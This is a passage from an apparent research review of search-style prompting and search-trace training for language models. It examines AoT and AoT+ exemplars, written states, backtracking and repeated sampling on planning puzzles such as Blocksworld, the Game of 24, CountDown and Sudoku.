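| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 15 | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 28 | 21 | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 29 | 22 | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5's 47% on the Blocksworld problems is a much greater achievement than GPT-4's 82% with AoT+, because GPT-5's problems were far larger. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the Blocksworld problems commonly used to test language models have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 actions. Theirs had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 actions. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) likewise found that Gemini 3 Pro could solve Blocksworld problems with over 100 goal blocks after seeing one solved example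 that contained no failed attempts.

Corrêa and colleagues think reasoning training probably caused the large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, although the two models also differ in other ways. A further hint is that in their written reasoning for Blocksworld, the Gemini models often put every block on the table first, as several of the AoT+ exemplars do, but without a demonstration.

The results leave room for improvement on Sokoban, where search matters most. The player pushes boxes around a grid and can't pull them back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved a third of these problems, fewer than the planning programs did. Some problems had up to 78 boxes, so size may be as much of an obstacle as dead ends. Corrêa and colleagues found that strong models can solve problems without search-style exemplars, but they did not test whether adding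 exemplars would help, on Sokoban or elsewhere.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested exemplars in mathematics more directly. They compared prompts with and without CoT exemplars on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems. All prompts told the model to reason step by step. Much of the apparent benefit of exemplars came from a scoring error. The standard software took the last number in an answer as the result, but models prompted without exemplars often put the result elsewhere, inside a marked box. After the researchers corrected this, exemplars did not consistently improve the results of recent models such as Qwen2.5 72B. Older or very small models, including LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3.2 1B, still improved significantly.

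Cheng and colleagues then used answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as exemplars. These usually worked better than ordinary CoT exemplars but gave little or no improvement over using no exemplars, and the models did not imitate the way R1 reflects on its own work. Weak models gained most from exemplars on these problems, whereas they gained least in the AoT+ tests, probably because a weak model can copy a short chain of sums but not a long search with accurate bookkeeping.

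### What developers advise

OpenAI discouraged the use of examples in prompts when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. VentureBeat quoted its guidance that they "may not enhance performance and can sometimes hinder it". OpenAI later softened this, advising users to start without examples and add some if needed, in guidance quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also told users to drop the phrase "think step by step" because reasoning models already work that way.

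The current guides continue in this direction. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired outcome and avoiding step-by-step instructions "unless the exact path matters". Users control the amount of reasoning with a setting instead of a longer exemplar. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI describes an effort parameter, with values from "none" to "max" depending on the model.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still recommends a few good examples, mainly to control format, tone and structure, though it says they also improve accuracy and consistency. Thinking is always on in Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so the comparison that Xia and colleagues made can't be repeated on them.

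Anthropic addressed worked reasoning more directly in earlier advice. It told users that Claude would follow the pattern of example reasoning in a prompt but might do better with "free rein to think in the way it deems best", and it recommended trying both. Deciding whether to include a search exemplar involves a similar choice.

Such guides reflect wide experience, mostly with office tasks and programming. They don't come with published experiments on hard search problems, so they are more useful for deciding what to try first than for judging whether AoT still helps at the limit of a model's ability.

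### Has training replaced the exemplars?

These results may mean that reasoning training now teaches models the search behavior that search-style prompts used to demonstrate. Reasoning models try several approaches, check them and backtrack without a demonstration, and they now solve Blocksworld problems much larger than those AoT+ was designed for. On problems of the original size, an exemplar can do little to improve their performance.

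The other reading is that exemplars still help on tasks that a reasoning model mostly fails. The best evidence for this is Claude 3.7's rise from 57 to 106 solved problems. GPT-5-Thinking's result in Schepanowski and Ling's sliding-tile experiment is much weaker evidence, because AoT's lead over CoT there is less than one standard error.

The two readings are compatible if the gain depends on how a model's skill compares with the difficulty of the task. A search exemplar can help a model that is able to search but doesn't search well enough unprompted. On the Game of 24, GPT-4 fit that description, but GPT-3.5 wasn't skilled enough. Claude 3.7 with thinking on may have been in GPT-4's position on a ten-city trip. As models improve, exemplars would still help, but on harder problems. This explanation is a guess, and the data also fit a simpler one in which the benefit fades as reasoning training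 gets better.

No study appears to have tested AoT or AoT+ prompts on the leading models of late 2026, though such a test could settle whether reasoning training has replaced search exemplars or only shifted their benefit to harder problems. A good test would use problems that grow steadily harder, like those of Corrêa and colleagues, and give the same model finished plans, direct chains or written-out searches as exemplars, at several effort settings. If training has replaced the exemplars, the three prompts should do equally well at every level of difficulty at high effort. If the benefit has shifted, written-out searches should do better than the other two on problems where the model is starting to fail.

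## Which part of the prompt produces the gain

The exemplars in AoT+ use partly random search traces instead of the human ones in plain AoT, and they repeat the problem's current state at intervals. Sel and colleagues tested each change alone and both together. AoT+R adds only the random traces, and AoT+M (M for memoization) adds only the repeated states. The table shows GPT-4's scores in percent. The last column averages all nine models over the four tasks.

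| Prompt | Search traces | State restated | Blocksworld | Logistics | List Functions | ACRE | All models and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | none | – | 35 | 14 | 38 | 28 | 19 |
| AoT | human | no | 45 | 24 | 58 | 46 | 31 |
| AoT+R | random | no | 44 | 24 | 56 | 46 | 31 |
| AoT+M | human | yes | 84 | 80 | 84 | 70 | 54 |
| AoT+ | random | yes | 82 | 80 | 84 | 72 | 54 |

Replacing the traces in the AoT exemplars with random ones never changed the score by more than 4 points in 36 combinations of model and task, so the human hints about promising moves seem to contribute very little. Restating the state raised the average by about 23 points with either kind of trace. AoT+ averages 35 points more than CoT. About two-thirds of that gain comes from restating the state, and the rest comes from switching from CoT to AoT.

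The benefit of restating states varied between models. On Logistics, AoT+M scored 60 points higher than AoT with LLaMA 3.1 70B, but only 10 points higher with Claude and with LLaMA 3.1 8B.

Random traces also worked on the tasks from the original AoT paper. They scored 70% in the Game of 24, where human traces scored 71%, and 54% on crossword words, where human traces scored 52%. Sel and colleagues had worried in that paper that exemplars resembling a random search might teach a model to keep retrying instead of solving the problem. The later results give little support to this worry, although every random trace still ends with the correct final steps.

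The scores for AoT and AoT+R are closer than one would expect for prompts with different exemplars. On Blocksworld, they differ by exactly 1 point for eight of the nine models and are equal for the ninth. If the test had 100 problems, the two prompts must have succeeded and failed on almost the same ones. The paper gives no error margins for these scores, so a replication by another group would be useful.

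### Do written states prevent errors?

Sel and colleagues argue that the gain comes from repeating the state in the text, because a model otherwise loses track of it. They tested this with LLaMA 3.1 70B on 200 Logistics games in which the model reached a depth of 20 actions under both AoT and AoT+, whether or not its solution was correct. They sampled 20 states at each depth from 1 to 20 and checked whether the state the model assumed matched the one its actions would have produced.

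AoT+ led to far fewer state errors than AoT. The paper plots the error rates but doesn't list them. Each plotted rate is based on 20 states at one depth, so its standard error can be as high as 11 percentage points. The overall gap is therefore more reliable than the shape of the curves.

This is fairly good evidence for the explanation, because it measures the supposed cause directly in a model whose accuracy on the task rose from 13% to 71%. But AoT traces, at least in the paper's Blocksworld example, list actions and not states, and Sel and colleagues don't explain how they worked out which state the model was assuming. They also cite this experiment as evidence that state errors grow under CoT, although it did not include CoT.

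They also measured how LLaMA-2-13B-chat, an older and smaller model, divides its attention over the text. On Blocksworld, the share of attention on the solution steps, rather than on the problem definition or the initial and goal states, fell from 86% with AoT to 27% with AoT+. On List Functions, it fell from 79% to 26%.

Sel and colleagues interpret this as a shift of attention towards the states the search has visited. But the model writes those states as part of its solution, so more attention to them should have raised the solution's share, not lowered it. The figures would make sense if the researchers grouped restated states with the initial and goal states, and counted only actions as solution steps. In that case, some of the fall would be automatic, because AoT+ adds text only to the first category. If they did count restated states as solution steps, the model was attending mostly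 to the problem definition, which does not fit the explanation. The attention figures are therefore weak evidence, and most of the support for the explanation comes from the state-error test.

### The missing comparison

All four AoT variants use search-style exemplars, so the ablation shows what written states add to a search but not what a search adds to written states. For GPT-4 on Blocksworld, the available scores are:

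| | Direct chain | Search-style exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| State not restated | 35% | 45% |
| State restated | not tested | 84% |

The missing test condition is chain-of-thought prompting with restated states and no backtracking. If GPT-4 scored about 80% with this prompt, backtracking would add almost nothing on this task. If it scored about 40%, written states would help mainly by keeping a search organized. The theoretical case for written states is compatible with either result.

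The CoT baseline was probably also very brief. Its Blocksworld answers averaged 67 tokens, and a ten-action plan takes roughly 50 in the checker's notation, which leaves little room for reasoning or for writing out the state after each move. Part of the gap between CoT and AoT+ may therefore come from explaining the solution at all, which an ordinary chain of thought could also do.

### What the AoT+ exemplars show

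The appendix of the AoT+ paper prints the exemplars for all four tasks. Blocksworld has six, each with four blocks. This is a condensed version of one of them:

```
Start: B on C. A and D on the table.
Goal:  A on B on D on C.
C has to be at the bottom, followed by D, B and A.
Pick up D. Stack D on C: impossible, C is covered. Backtrack.
Unstack B from C. Put B down.   State: all blocks on the table
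Pick up D. Stack D on C.        State: D on C; A, B on the table
Pick up B. Stack B on D.        State: B on D on C; A on the table
Pick up A. Stack A on B.        State: A on B on D on C
```

Two of the six exemplars backtrack, each after a single illegal move. The abandoned attempts contain three actions in all, one of them legal, compared with 52 in the six final plans. Both times the solver returns to the start, so no exemplar explores a path for several steps or returns to a state in the middle of one. A line with the current state nearly always follows every second action.

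Five of the six exemplars put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up, and the other needs only two actions. Most of the exemplars explain this plan in words, so a model can imitate it without searching.

These exemplars don't match the description of AoT+ very well. They lack the "1.2.1" labels shown in the body of the paper, they contain no jumps between failed attempts, and they all include human reasoning. They look more like AoT+M exemplars. If Sel and colleagues used them for the AoT+ scores, then AoT+ and AoT+M both had human traces on this task, and we would expect GPT-4 to score about the same with AoT+ (82%) and AoT+M (84%). The comparison of AoT with AoT+R would then be the only Blocksworld test of random traces.

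The three Logistics exemplars contain no backtracking. The two complete ones deliver the packages one at a time and list the positions of the planes, trucks and remaining packages after each delivery, which is every 3 to 11 actions. The other exemplar follows the same pattern, but its reasoning starts at step 5 of a 21-action plan, apparently because the beginning is missing.

One of the Logistics exemplars contains a state error. A truck drives to the airport in step 6 and never moves again, but all four later lists place it back where it started. The plan still works because it does not need that truck again. GPT-4 solved 80% of Logistics problems with this prompt, so exemplars can be useful despite state errors. This fits the finding by Min and colleagues that the form of a demonstration can matter more than its correctness.

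The exemplars for the other two tasks differ in how much search they contain. The three ACRE exemplars contain deductions of each object's status but no failed attempts. Two of the seven List Functions exemplars include an early guess that is replaced after it fails to fit all the pairs.

Logistics therefore comes close to providing the missing comparison. Its AoT+ exemplars are direct chains with the states written out, but they also explain a good method for the task, so either the method or the states could have caused GPT-4's large gain there.

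The prompts for CoT, AoT, AoT+R and AoT+M would help to separate the effect of the written states from that of the explained method, but the appendix does not include them. Sel and colleagues also published a supplementary file, but the only content the paper mentions is the code for Tree-Planner. If the AoT prompts explained the same methods as the AoT+ prompts, the written states account for the 39-point difference between AoT and AoT+M on Blocksworld. If they didn't, the explained method may account for much of it.

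### Explaining a procedure without search

*Chain of Thoughtlessness* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), a study from a rival group, suggests that the method matters a great deal. It compares several CoT prompts for Blocksworld, none of which demonstrates a search. Valmeekam and Kambhampati also helped develop LLM-Modulo.

They tested the prompts on 261 problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. These were the results, in percent correct:

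| What the exemplars show | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General problems, plans only | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| General problems, with the state before and after each action | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| General problems, with the clear-and-rebuild procedure | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Stacking problems, plans only | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking problems, with a stacking procedure | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

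The prompt with states also explains why each action is legal. With it, GPT-4 solved only two more problems than with plans alone, and Claude did worse by 12 points, or about 4.5 standard errors. *When Does AI Make Fewer Mistakes in Planning?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes how researchers have since trained models on a similar format of action, justification and resulting state.

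The clear-and-rebuild prompt uses the same example problems as the prompt with states, so GPT-4's 44-point difference between them must come from the reasoning text. Examples of stacking problems helped GPT-4 very little when they gave only plans, but brought it to 59% when they also explained how to build the stack. Familiarity with the type of problem therefore doesn't explain the benefit of a procedure.

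Five of the six AoT+ exemplars also use clear-and-rebuild. An ordinary CoT prompt that included this procedure might therefore achieve much of AoT+'s gain on Blocksworld without a search, and perhaps without stating the full state.

However, the two studies used different test problems, so their scores can't fill the missing cell. Stechly and colleagues used problems in which all blocks start on the table, so there is nothing to dismantle and only the rebuilding half of the procedure matters. They also tested stacks of up to 20 blocks, although the exemplars only built stacks of two or three. Accuracy fell quickly as the stacks grew, and they concluded that the models were matching patterns and had not learned a general procedure. The problems usually used to test language models, including those in the AoT+ benchmark, are much smaller.

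Stechly and colleagues' way of writing states makes large problems especially hard. A 20-block stack takes 38 actions, and recording every fact about every block before and after each action means writing roughly 2,300 facts, any of which could be wrong. AoT+ uses one short line for every two actions, so the failure of the long records is only weak evidence against the short lines.

A better test would try eight prompts on the same set of problems, covering every combination of an explained procedure, written states and backtracking. This would show whether each element helps by itself or only alongside the others.

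Stechly and colleagues also tried exemplars with incorrect reasoning on two simple tasks. One asks whether a coin is still heads up after people have flipped it or left it alone, and the other asks for the last letters of a list of words. On the coin task, accuracy was 97% with incorrect reasoning and 99% with correct reasoning. On the letter task, it was 48% and 51%. As with the misplaced truck in Logistics, the models seem to have relied more on the layout of the exemplars than on their details.

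### How the state is written

Other work varies the description of the state while keeping the model and task fixed. In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested open models with about 4 to 70 billion parameters on simple games in which the model chooses one action at a time. One game was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A score of 1 means the model completed the task in every run.

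The format of the puzzle description had a large effect on some models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 in the Tower of Hanoi when plain sentences described the disks, but only 0.27 with the same information in labelled lists and 0.22 with it in a grid of numbers. Some models mistook the −1 that marked an empty place in the grid for a disk. Plain language was the most reliable format overall. This may favour AoT+, which describes Blocksworld states in short phrases such as "D on C".

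Wong and colleagues also replaced the full history of a game with a running summary of at most 25 tokens, which the model updated after every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, this helped seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-R1-14B, for example, rose from 0.46 to 0.70. In another game, where the player has to fetch a message and avoid an enemy, half of the models did worse with summaries, which often left out details needed for the next decision, such as distances.

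In a test of how much faulty summaries lower scores, a program supplied the exact positions of the disks. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with the full history. Its own summaries raised the score to 0.49 despite their errors, and the exact positions raised it to 0.57.

A test with maps had the opposite result. In a grid world, the small model Qwen2.5VL-7B had to find an object and pick it up. It succeeded in 24% of runs without a map, 68% when it drew its own, and 16% when a program gave it a correct one. Wong and colleagues think that drawing the map made the model work through the positions step by step. Another possible reason they mention is that the supplied map used an unfamiliar layout.

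Sel and colleagues compare restating the state to memoization, but this may account for only part of the benefit. Writing the state also makes the model compute it before choosing the next action, which would help even if the model never referred to it later.

Earlier studies that Wong and colleagues describe also found benefits from changing the description. Replacing sentences with symbols improved planning in some settings, and summaries of past rounds helped agents in a routing game settle on stable choices. None of these studies tested search-style exemplars. Agents in interactive games also receive the real result of each move, while a model prompted with AoT must track hypothetical moves itself, so accurate states may matter more for the model.

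### Why the Game of 24 is different

The Game of 24 provides the comparison that is missing for Blocksworld, because its CoT exemplars already list the numbers left after each step. GPT-4 solved only 4% of the puzzles with these exemplars, against 71% with AoT, so writing out the states is not enough here. The model has only two or three numbers to keep track of, and no fixed procedure like clear-and-rebuild leads to 24 without trial and error.

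Sel and colleagues also varied how much search the prompt's examples showed. In the standard AoT prompt, each example explores one to three first operations, two on average. Examples in a short version reach the solution within one or two, and those in a long version add three to five failed ones. GPT-4 visited fewer states with the short version and more with the long one.

The short version solved 48% of the puzzles, which is 23 points (about 3.4 standard errors) below standard AoT but 44 points above CoT. An appendix to the AoT paper describes the short exemplars as containing only a single first operation. If that is accurate, they never show a solver abandoning a first operation, only working through the pairs of numbers that remain after a good one. These exemplars still produced about two-thirds of AoT's gain over CoT.

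The long version of AoT, whose exemplars contain more search, solved somewhat fewer puzzles than the standard version. Long answers are more likely to reach the token limit, which already caused some of standard AoT's failures. The paper also prints only four exemplars for the long version, compared with ten for the standard one, so the prompts differ in more than the amount of search.

Part of the gain might come from the variety of numbers in a search trace rather than from the search itself. Sel and colleagues showed an older model, text-davinci-003, a series of correct equations that all equalled 10, then asked it for simple results such as 11 − 2. The more of these equations they added, the less likely the model was to give the right answer. CoT exemplars for the Game of 24 have the same weakness because their final calculations all equal 24, while an AoT exemplar contains dozens of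 other results.

This bias can explain why GPT-4 wrote "= 24" after an expression that equals 4, but it probably explains little of the 67-point gap, because most CoT chains had already failed after the first operation. In those chains, a model without the bias would correctly report a result other than 24, but it still wouldn't solve the puzzle.

AoT may work simply because the model makes many attempts in one answer, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The AoT paper prints a prompt that could test it but reports no score for that prompt. The prompt's exemplars list guesses that are each a complete expression, and they never return to an intermediate state. For 4 4 6 8, the guesses come to 40, 12 and finally 24. A score near 71% would mean that repeated attempts in one answer are enough, while a much lower score would be evidence that returning to a partial solution matters.

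## What happens when models are trained on search traces

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which texts GPT-4 was trained on. They may include solved Game of 24 puzzles and explanations of depth-first search, so a prompting experiment can't fully separate the effect of the exemplars from the effect of its earlier training. Researchers who train a model themselves have more control, because they can train one copy on direct solutions and another on searches for the same problems. They can also generate thousands of traces with a program, so the result doesn't depend on one person's ten exemplars.

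In a small test, Sel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 900 Game of 24 examples. Training on direct chains raised its accuracy from 3% to 12%. Training on AoT traces instead raised it to 63%, not far below the 71% that GPT-4 reached with AoT exemplars in its prompt. If the test used the usual 100 puzzles, the gap between the two fine-tuned models is almost 9 standard errors.

GPT-3.5 gained nothing from a handful of AoT examples in its prompt, but after training on 900 of them, it could do the arithmetic and keep track of the search. The minimum skill that AoT prompting requires may therefore be partly the ability to learn a long procedure from a few examples. However, an AoT answer in this game is about 22 times as long as a CoT answer, so the AoT model had far more text to learn from than the CoT model, and it also wrote far more on each test puzzle.

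### Search against repeated sampling

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained two models from scratch, each with 250 million parameters, on the same 500,000 puzzles from CountDown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. In one puzzle, the target is 18 and the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44, so a solution is (74 + 24) − (36 + 44). One model learned only from correct solutions, and the other from complete searches by simple programs, including the 43% of searches that never reached the target. The model trained on searches solved 51% of new puzzles, compared with 26% for the model trained on solutions.

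Both kinds of trace list the numbers left after every operation, so writing out these states can't explain the difference. This comparison is close to the one missing from the AoT+ experiments. However, a search could run to about 4,000 tokens, while a direct solution has only three operations, so the model trained on searches had many more tries.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared search and direct models given the same amount of computation. They trained small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for CountDown and 38 million for Sudoku. The search model learned from depth-first traces, and the direct model learned from the same traces with every failed branch removed. For CountDown, the direct model trained only on the 285,000 puzzles that the search program had solved, so it didn't see more solved puzzles than the search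 model did.

At test time, the search model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model produced as many separate solutions as the same amount of computation allowed, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was correct. The comparison included the extra computation that attention needs in longer texts. On 200 new puzzles per game, the direct model solved more at every compute budget in CountDown, but the search model solved more in Sudoku.

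The direct model's win in CountDown depends on a checker to pick out a correct answer from its samples. When Qin and colleagues took the most common answer instead, the model did only about as well as with a single sample. Votes can split between different correct solutions, as in the Game of 24. The search model relies less on a checker because its traces already compare each final number with the target.

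Qin and colleagues think CountDown and Sudoku differ mainly in depth. CountDown with four numbers takes three operations and has 1,152 possible paths, whereas their Sudoku boards had 50 to 60 cells to fill. To test this, they joined two CountDown puzzles, so that the first four numbers had to produce a fifth and the remaining four had to reach the final target. The direct model's lead shrank, and the search model overtook the direct model at some budgets. The joined puzzle's halfway goal also favours search, because a search can keep a correct first half while it works on the second. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells in advance reduced the search model's lead at 38 million parameters, but results at 17 million were unclear.

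### Why search lost at CountDown

The search model copied the weaknesses of the depth-first program that wrote its training traces. The program solved only 57% of the CountDown training puzzles, and the model tended to make many wrong attempts on the same puzzles where the program had made many before succeeding. The direct model had no search order to copy, and it solved most of its puzzles in fewer than ten attempts. Larger search models, with up to 144 million parameters, did no better at CountDown, but they did improve at Sudoku, where the program that wrote the traces solved almost every board and so there was more to learn from them.

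Qin and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of 32 search strategies. This helped, but the model still didn't beat the direct model. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes another remedy, which adds steps from the best solution to a model's own failed searches, then trains the model on the result.

The traces also spelled out steps that the model could have done silently. With 18 and 11 left and a target of 16, a trace shows 18 − 11 = 7, a rejection, a return to the previous step, 18 + 11 = 29 and another rejection. Qin and colleagues trained another model on traces without the last step of each path. It solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, level with the direct model, while the original solved 102. It solved 41 puzzles that the original missed and missed 19 that the original solved, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Part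 of the gain may come from fitting more of the search into 4,096 tokens. AoT exemplars for the Game of 24 already save some of this space by listing all four final results on one line.

### Reinforcement learning on top of the traces

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. Qin and colleagues applied it to both CountDown models, using puzzles from the earlier training. The search model improved at every budget, to about the level the direct model had reached before reinforcement learning. At the largest budget, it solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, more than the program it had learned from. Its search order also became less like the program's.

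The direct model changed differently. It now solved 82 of the 200 puzzles (41%) at the first attempt, all of which its earlier version could solve within 64 attempts. But its samples had become so similar that taking more helped little. The 41% also weakens Sel and colleagues' conclusion from GPT-3.5 that fine-tuning can't replace writing out the options. A tiny model that never writes a failed attempt can solve many such puzzles, although it needed far more training than 900 examples.

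Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, proved that reinforcement learning can teach a model to backtrack when training on direct solutions doesn't. Their toy problem is a maze with W corridors, each containing K stretches with L parallel paths. A model trained only on shortest routes never learns how to leave a wrong corridor. On its way out, it meets points where one path leads towards the exit and L lead back in, so finding a given target takes on the order of W × Lᴷ steps. With five paths and three stretches, Lᴷ is 125. A model rewarded for reaching the target and penalised for long routes learns to leave a wrong corridor directly, and needs on the order of W × K steps. Another model trained on its routes also learns to do this.

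The exponential gap depends on the model having to walk back from dead ends itself. If a checker returned it to the entrance after each dead end, the model trained on shortest routes would also need only about W × K steps, because it goes straight to the end of whichever corridor it picks. Repeated sampling works the same way, which is how Qin and colleagues' direct model could do so well without learning to backtrack.

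The best amount of backtracking in the training traces varies by task. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, fine-tuned models on traces with a set number of backtracks and then applied reinforcement learning. Besides CountDown and Sudoku, they used Arc 1D, in which the model has to infer a rule that changes one row of coloured cells into another. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B, in percent correct:

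| Backtracks per training trace | Arc 1D | CountDown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1 | 38.6 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 59.4 | 20.8 |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 89.3 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 91.4 | 31.4 | 28.0 |

Two smaller models also did best after training on traces with no backtracks for Arc 1D and one backtrack for CountDown. Sudoku training was unstable. Qwen2.5 3B scored 29% after training on traces with five backtracks but 0% with one or ten, so the exact optimum for Sudoku means little.

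More backtracking also meant longer answers. On CountDown, the 3B model averaged 109 tokens per answer after training on direct solutions and 796 after training on traces with one backtrack, while its accuracy rose from 39% to 70%. Generating seven direct answers and using a checker to pick out a correct one might have done as well with about the same number of tokens.

A 2026 revision of the paper adds two tests. On CountDown, Qwen3.5 2B also did best with traces containing one backtrack, scoring 48% compared with 35% for traces with none. On the MATH problems, traces with one backtrack raised a 0.5B model's score from 21% to 26%. But a much stronger model produced those traces by rewriting the standard solutions, so its clearer explanations may have helped as much as the backtracking.

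### Form and correctness

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models of similar size the same reinforcement learning on CountDown. Qwen2.5 3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 3.2 3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked, whereas Llama rarely did.

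They then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of traces that contained backtracking and other search habits, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. Traces that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Filler traces of the same length did not help and left Llama at 30 to 35%, which matches Wei and colleagues' result with rows of dots in a prompt. These results are good evidence that the habits mattered more than the extra length, at least as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which can later correct faulty content.

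Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested form and content without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on 4,618 long traces from a reasoning model, then repeated the training with altered traces. These are the average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
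| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted, written-up solution kept | 49.5% |
| Steps swapped for ones from other problems | 44.5% |

The paper lists 56.7% for the original model, but its four scores average 54.2%. Training on traces with wrong answers lowered the average by only 3.2 points, and 2.5 of those points come from three problems on AIME, a competition with 30 questions. The order of the steps mattered far more. After training on shuffled traces, the model began over 92% of its responses with words such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

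Li and colleagues conclude that the content of individual steps has little effect. This conclusion has a limit, since the 2.7% score shows that a model can't learn from traces in which every number is random. The traces with wrong answers also came from a strong reasoning model, so many of their steps were probably sound.

Deleting the steps left only a direct, correct explanation of each solution, and training on these explanations lowered the score below the original model's. Training on short worked solutions from another dataset also lowered all four test scores. Those solutions differ from the long traces in source and style as well as in backtracking, so they may have been worse training material for this model.

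Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on long traces with sampling repeatedly from the original model. On one benchmark of olympiad problems, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the best of 2 to 16 samples. A similar fine-tuned model used nearly seven times as many tokens per answer as the original on that benchmark, so training gave roughly the same benefit as repeated sampling for the same number of tokens. The main advantage of training was that it didn't require a perfect checker to pick the best answer.

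### Training on written states

Training on written states has helped planning less than AoT+ prompts did. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on plans of 3 to 16 actions from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld and Logistics. In one version, the training text also gave the conditions that made each action legal and the changes it caused. They scored plans both on whether every action was legal and on whether the plan was fully valid, meaning that it also reached the goal:

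| Test problems | Measure | Plans only | With conditions and effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains, familiar lengths | Valid | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Familiar domains, 17 to 32 actions | Valid | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| Two new domains | All actions legal | 75.5% | 100% |
| Two new domains | Valid | 0% | 0% |

In the new domains, the model made only legal moves but never reached the goal. On the longer plans, the extra text made results somewhat worse, a difference of about 3 standard errors over 1,600 problems. Another version, which added a goal countdown to the conditions and effects, found valid plans for 24% of the long problems, and for 54% when it was given the first 15 actions. The number of actions left was then within the lengths it had trained on, so the extra text seems to help mainly at familiar lengths.

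Huang and colleagues also trained a model on plans with inserted mistakes, each followed by a marker and the right action. It flagged 98% of wrong steps but found no more valid plans than before. Each mistake was a single action placed too early, so the model had little chance to learn how to back out of a dead end several steps deep.

These results are consistent with the large gains from written states in AoT+ prompts. The fine-tuned model could already solve almost every problem of familiar length from plans alone, which GPT-4 with CoT exemplars could not. In addition, the extra text described changes, while AoT+ exemplars give the current position of everything in a short line.

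### From training to prompting

On the Game of 24, AoT prompting beat the estimates for CoT sampling at the same cost, but in Qin and colleagues' CountDown tests, sampling beat search. Training probably explains much of this difference. Their direct model had trained on 285,000 solved puzzles, enough to learn which openings tend to work. GPT-4 learns little about openings from a few CoT exemplars, and its samples often repeated the same bad ones. We can therefore infer little about prompted models from the training result, though it suggests that sampling gets stronger as a model's first guesses improve.

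Copying a poor search order should also be less of a problem with prompting than with training. Qin and colleagues trained their models only on search traces, whereas GPT-4 has already learned which sums tend to look promising, and ten exemplars don't erase that. This would fit the finding that random traces worked as well as human ones in AoT+ prompts.

The advantage of search on deep problems is more likely to carry over to prompted models, because it comes from the problems themselves. But these models still have to keep an accurate record throughout a long search.

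A prompt contains far fewer examples than a training set. GPT-3.5 needed hundreds of AoT traces, and the models trained from scratch needed hundreds of thousands or more. With only one or a few demonstrations, a model can pick up the wrong features. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that copied steps, and even conclusions, from a demonstration because its wording resembled the question, and others that missed a helpful idea in the demonstration. Varied traces make such copying less useful during training, but a prompt with a single search example lacks that variety.

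## What the written traces reveal about search

When a model writes "Go back to 8 6 4 4", it may really resume from that state, or it may only imitate the look of a search. Accuracy can't settle which, because a model can also reach the right answer through a lucky guess or a procedure it already knows. Some researchers have therefore checked the traces themselves. In the Game of 24, a written search should pass five tests:

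1. Each step is legal. After 8 × 6 = 48, the numbers left are 48 4 4.
2. After a dead end, the model resumes from a state it really visited, with every number in place.
3. It doesn't keep reopening states that it has already ruled out.
4. It recognises dead ends, and it recognises 24 when it gets there.
5. The answer depends on the steps, so changing the steps can change the answer.

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) formalized much of this in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*. They define a systematic exploration as valid (each state is directly reachable from the one before), effective (it reaches a goal) and necessary (every state helps to reach a goal or to rule out an alternative). They call a state a dead end once the solver has explored everything directly reachable from it, so the state 48 4 4 becomes a dead end only after the solver has tried its branches.

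Taken literally, this definition rules out backtracking in the Game of 24, because no operation turns 48 4 4 back into 8 6 4 4. It needs an extra rule that lets the solver return to earlier states. It also requires success, so a careful search that runs out of tokens doesn't count. It omits the fifth test as well, so a trace that a model wrote to justify an answer it already had could meet all three conditions.

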